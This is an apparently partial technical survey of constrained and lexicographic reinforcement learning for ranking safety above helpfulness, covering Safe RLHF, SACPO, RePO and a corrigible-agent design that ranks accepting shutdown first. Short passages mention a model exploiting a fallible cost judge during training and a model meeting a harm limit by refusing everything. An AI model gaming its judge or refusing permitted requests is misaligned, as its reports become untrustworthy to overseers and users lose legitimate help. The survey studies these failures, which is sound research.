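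Let $v(d)$ be the highest return attainable with cost limit $d$, and $\lambda^*$ an optimal multiplier at that limit. No policy can beat the optimal priced score, so for every $\pi$

$$J(\pi)+\lambda^*\,(d-C(\pi))\le v(d).$$

Suppose an error $e$ in the constraint stage relaxes the limit to $d+e$. Any policy within the new limit has $C(\pi)-d\le e$, and therefore

$$v(d+e)\le v(d)+\lambda^* e\;\le\; v(d)+\frac{v(d)-J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}\,e,$$

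where the last step uses the bound from Slater's condition, with a policy $\bar\pi$ that meets the limit by a margin $\xi$. For the robot, relaxing the limit from 0.2 to 0.21 raises the best reward from 7 to 7.1, exactly ten times the error.

The robot earns the extra reward by causing more harm than the designer meant to allow, so it isn't a benefit. In the stricter setting, where the first stage should have reached a cost of zero, each unit of cost allows 60 more units of reward. If that stage stops at a cost of 0.01 and the designer allows another 0.01 as a tolerance, the second stage can earn 1.2 instead of 0.6, and so look twice as successful only because the first stage fell slightly short.

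Setting the limit too tight lowers the reward. If it is too tight by $e$, with $e$ no larger than $\xi$, the designer can run $\bar\pi$ in a fraction $e/\xi$ of episodes and the old optimum in the rest. This meets the tighter limit and loses at most $e\,(v(d)-J(\bar\pi))/\xi$. Ding and colleagues deliberately tighten the limit to obtain a final policy with no violation. Aiming for 0.19 instead of 0.2 lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 and leaves a margin of 0.01 for errors in training, which seems a good trade.

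### Why a strict order needs a tolerance

Both bounds divide by the margin $\xi$, and a strict order leaves no margin.

In a finite problem without entropy, an optimal multiplier still exists. With a limit of zero, every multiplier from 60 upward is optimal for the three-action robot. Because the optimal values have no upper bound, an algorithm can't use Slater's condition to decide how far to let the multiplier rise.

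With an entropy term, no finite multiplier brings the cost to zero, because the robot always gives the careful action some probability. The multiplier therefore keeps rising without limit. At temperature 1, it passes 82 when the cost is 0.01 and 106 when the cost is 0.001. If the constraint tolerates a cost of 0.01, the multiplier settles at 82, and the robot is careful 10% of the time and idle the rest.

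The tolerance also provides the margin that the theorems require, but the same problems return if it is very small. Tran and colleagues' bound contains $1/\xi^6$, so halving a small tolerance can multiply the required number of episodes by 64. The multiplier can also grow without bound as the tolerance shrinks, as it did for the robot with a continuous speed, and the reward then becomes far more sensitive to measurement errors. A designer who wants strict priority has to decide how much extra harm is negligible, and choosing a smaller amount makes training slower and less stable.

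### Conditions by method

The first three rows of the table restate the theorems for lexicographic Q-learning, policy gradients at separate speeds, and CRPO. "Margin" means Slater's condition. "Exact values" means the theorem assumes the agent can evaluate any policy perfectly, which leaves out exploration.

| Method | Exploration | Room to spare | Learning rates | Function class | Policy guaranteed |
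|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic Q-learning | Every action in every state, forever | Small positive tolerance | Shrinking | Tables | Final, in the limit |
| Policy gradients at separate speeds | Broad coverage of states | Shrinking tolerance | Shrinking at different speeds | Linear critics or very wide networks | Final, in the limit |
| CRPO | Accurate value estimates each round | One feasible policy | Fixed, of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Tables or two-layer networks | Random draw from those that passed |
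| Ordinary primal-dual | Exact values | Margin | Fixed | Tables | Average over training |
| Regularised primal-dual | Exact values | Margin | Fixed, of order $\varepsilon^4$ to $\varepsilon^6$ | Tables or log-linear | Last iterate |
| Look-ahead primal-dual | Exact values, starts in every state | Margin | Fixed | Tables | Last iterate |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Exact values, starts in every state | One feasible policy | Set by the penalty | Tables or log-linear | Last iterate |
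| Dual descent, Ying and colleagues | Exact values, every policy visits every state | Margin | Fixed | Tables | Retrained at the final multipliers |
| Dual descent, Lu and colleagues | Exact values | Margin | Fixed, of order $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^4$ for multipliers | Tables or log-linear | Retrained at the final multipliers |
| Online primal-dual, Tran and colleagues | Bonus for rarely tried actions | Margin | Fixed | Linear or more general | Last iterate |

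## Has the ordering been used to train language models?

Several methods for training language models put safety ahead of helpfulness, though few use a strict order. Most treat helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost, and solve a problem close to a CMDP. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole answer $y$ is the action, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer.

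Neither signal comes from the environment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then trains to score well, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training. With a cost model for harm and a multiplier $\lambda$, the objective is

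$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures the drift and $\beta$ is the weight on it. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If the reference gave every answer the same probability, the penalty would be equivalent to an entropy bonus at temperature $\beta$. A real reference gives some answers much higher probability than others, so the penalty preserves only the variety that the reference already has. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however good it is.

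### Training for both at once

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the constrained approach to language models. Annotators ranked each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels, so that a positive cost means a harmful answer. They then trained the language model using an ordinary primal-dual method with a limit on the average cost.

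Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it for three rounds, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round onward. The share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons, annotators rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights gave up one objective for the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did.

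This is joint training, with no separate safety stage. Like other ordinary primal-dual methods, it isn't guaranteed to converge in its last iterate, which is the model that developers deploy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that a look-ahead version does, assuming that training can adjust the probability of each answer directly. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights, which changes the probabilities of many answers at once.

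### When two stages equal one

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the best policy above splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]\,e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The bracket is the best policy for helpfulness alone. If a second stage uses that policy as its new reference and trains only on harmlessness, with a drift penalty of $\beta/\lambda$, it reaches the joint optimum. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* and built their method, SACPO, on it. Either stage can come first because the factors can be multiplied in either order.

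Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a refusal, general advice and detailed instructions. Give them the rewards and costs of the workshop robot's three actions, and let the reference choose each equally often. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=12.7$, the stages give:

| Training | Refusal | General | Detailed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | under 0.01% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.49 |
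| Harmlessness only | 78% | 22% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Both, in either order | 0.7% | 74% | 25% | 0.20 |

The order therefore does not prioritize either objective. The multiplier alone determines how harmful the final model is, and the order affects only the model between the stages.

The result holds only if each stage reaches its exact optimum, the KL divergence takes this form, and the second stage measures drift from the first stage's policy. If the second stage measured drift from the original reference instead, the first stage would have no effect on the final optimum. A harmlessness stage would then always give the result in the second row of the table.

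### Stepwise alignment in practice

SACPO can use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for each stage. DPO rearranges the closed form to express the difference in reward between two answers through the policy itself:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

It can then fit the policy directly to people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning.

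Wachi and colleagues trained the same Alpaca-7B model on the preference data from the Safe RLHF project. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 adversarial ones. Training for helpfulness first and harmlessness second, the reverse of putting constraints first, made the model much safer and only slightly less helpful. It beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The opposite order mostly gave comparable models, as the theorem predicts, but the gap was noticeable at some settings. Wachi and colleagues suspect imperfect optimisation or the limits of what the network can represent, but say they have no definitive explanation.

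They tried a range of fixed values for the multiplier $\lambda$, because measuring a language model's safety is too noisy and slow to update $\lambda$ during training. A variant that needs less compute trains one helpful model and one very cautious model and averages their weights. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities would give exactly the best policy for an intermediate $\lambda$. Averaging the weights approximates this, and it worked well in their tests.

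The theoretical guarantee weakens quickly as errors grow, because the bound on the safety violation contains a factor of $\exp(2\Gamma/\beta)$, where $\Gamma$ combines the errors in the reward, the cost and the multiplier. At $\beta=0.1$, a combined error of 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 7, and an error of 0.5 by about 22,000.

### Does later training undo the safety stage?

The usual worry about training for safety first is that the helpfulness stage will erase the safety training, as further training did in some of the control tasks described earlier. There is good evidence for this worry in chatbots. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, describes experiments in which researchers removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 by fine-tuning them on adversarial data. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened it, but less.

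In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness and harmlessness, in both orders. They measured how much more strongly each trained model favoured the better of two fixed answers than the original model did, which is the right-hand side of the DPO formula, averaged over pairs. On the HH-RLHF dataset, helpfulness training cut an earlier gain in harmlessness by 23.6%, while the reverse order cut the gain in helpfulness by 68.8%.

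These percentages suggest that the order matters a great deal, but the final models are similar. If the closed form held exactly, the margins from training on each objective alone would simply add up. On HH-RLHF they nearly do:

| Margin | Sum of the separate effects | Harmlessness first | Helpfulness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

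Most of the apparent forgetting is therefore what the theorem predicts for objectives that partly conflict. Training for harmlessness first did slightly better on both objectives. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, training on either objective alone improved both margins, and later helpfulness training raised the harmlessness margin further. But margins on fixed answers don't measure how often a model writes harmful answers itself.

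Plaut studied agents that use tools, where the danger often comes from how the agent carries out a legitimate request. One model was asked to raise a patient's dose without being told by how much, and it guessed. Plaut trained four open models with DPO on half of the 144 tasks in a simulated benchmark and tested them on the other half. Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained in the reverse order kept, on average, between 4% and 11% of the helpfulness gain.

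Both orders ended close to the model trained only for safety. This fits the theorem if the safety data had the stronger effect, but Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Training on both objectives at once gave no better trade-off, even though the data included runs that were both safe and helpful. Plaut's result is encouraging for safety-first training, but it comes from one benchmark and models well behind the state of the art.

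### When the average hides harmful answers

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but they relaxed this to a limit on the average cost because that was easier to train. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

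RePO replaces each cost $c$ with $\max(c,0)$, so a very safe answer can no longer offset a harmful one. In the example, the average becomes 2.5 and the model fails. During training, safe answers affect only the helpfulness objective, while harmful answers also affect the cost objective, whose weight can only rise, up to a cap. Once that weight is large, RePO nearly matches CRPO's switching between reward and cost steps, except that it switches for each answer instead of for the whole policy.

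A limit of zero on the new cost leaves no margin, so Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues prove that if the weight can grow without bound, the problem is still equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, but the cap on the weight removes that guarantee.

They trained Alpaca-7B and compared it with published Safe RLHF and SACPO models:

| Model | Change in helpfulness | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
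|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

RePO did best on every measure. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model it was again the safest, with 91.5% of its answers safe according to the cost model, although SACPO improved helpfulness more.

Other methods change what the constraint measures. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires safety with a chosen level of confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets two limits, one on harmful help with dangerous requests and one on refusals of harmless ones, each with its own multiplier. The second limit stops a model from meeting the first by refusing everything. Each limit still applies to an average, so a model can meet both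 and occasionally give a dangerous answer.

### When the judge is wrong

A language model's cost is estimated by another model, whereas the workshop robot's collisions can be observed directly. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. The human labels were uncertain too, since annotators agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time.

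When few answers are harmful, a judge with 86% accuracy can penalise more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge classifies 86% of each kind correctly. It would flag 43 harmful answers and 133 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the answers it penalised would be harmless. Strict priority makes this worse, because the model would be trained to give up any amount of helpfulness to avoid these mistaken penalties.

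A model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train RePO and to produce the third column of the table above. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers as safe, though mostly on different prompts, and it ranked SACPO above Safe RLHF, while the cost model ranked them the other way round. Both judges ranked RePO first, so its advantage over the other methods is more credible than either judge's percentage of safe answers.

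Plaut guarded against this problem by testing every model with a judge that had not supplied its training data. Another response is to keep the judge's uncertainty by using its estimated probability that an answer is safe as the reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that this worked better than using a yes-or-no verdict from the same judge. Training a Llama model on that probability alone cut the success rate of attacks to between 4% and 15%, but every resulting model was less helpful than the original. Adding a reward for helpfulness made Llama more helpful than the original, but did not do the same for a second model, Qwen.

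### Building the order into the training signal

A designer can also apply the order to individual answers instead of setting a limit on harm. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *SPA* that fully minimising harm before training for helpfulness is infeasible in a large network. Their method has a model write several answers to each prompt, score them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and write an improved one. It then builds training pairs in which the preferred answer is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful.

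An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's harmlessness score rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14 after training on 300 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. When Huang and colleagues tested it on a different set of prompts, its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

The method also weakens its own ordering by giving each pair a weight based on the difference between the two answers' total scores. If one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness and another scores 7 and 6, the first ranks higher under the strict order. But both totals are 13, so the pair gets a weight of zero and has no effect on training. When Huang and colleagues trained on the second set of prompts, adding these weights raised helpfulness from 5.45 to 6.22 and slightly lowered harmlessness, from 8.92 to 8.85.

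*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a simpler rule, a threshold order, as a baseline. If both answers are harmless, the more helpful one is preferred. Otherwise, the less harmful one is. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) builds a similar ranking into a single reward for language models that plan robot tasks, treating safety violations as worse than failing to reach the goal.

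OpenAI has used a related idea to train a deployed model, GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is, but a refusal can still get some reward if it includes an explanation and safe alternatives.

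The experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new reward made answers safer than refusal training did on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. But multiplying helpfulness by safety doesn't produce a lexicographic order with safety first. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 for a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4.

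### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the ranking to the whole design of a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives, in this order: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task.

The combination that Nayebi calls lexicographic is a weighted sum, $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$, with large enough gaps between the weights. One condition is $\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$, where $B$ is the largest possible task reward. As in the earlier derivation of a large enough weight, this works only because the task reward is bounded.

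Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, an agent following the best policy always asks before acting, leaves the off switch alone and tells the truth. If the agent learns its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error. The agent also benefits the human on average, provided the human switches it off whenever the proposed action looks worse than shutting down. An agent that asks before every action needs a lot of the human's attention.

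The extension to many steps is much weaker than it appears. It requires each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by $B$. But the smallest margin is at most $\alpha_4$, and the other conditions make $B_{\max}$ more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. The discount factor $\gamma$ must therefore be below 0.1, so a reward one step ahead counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one, and rewards later in a long task count for almost nothing. Scaling up all the weights doesn't help, because both sides of the inequality grow together. Widening the gaps between the weights lowers the limit on $\gamma$ further. If each safety weight is ten times the next, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.0005.

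The guarantee of benefit over many steps has a similar problem. It requires the worst expected task reward during safe operation to be at least $B$, the highest possible. Even when the worst expected reward equals $B$, the bound allows no error.

Nayebi suggests estimating the objectives with existing tools, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. The ranking would then depend on learned judges as fallible as the cost models above. Because obedience ranks first, the agent would give the most weight to errors in the judge of obedience.
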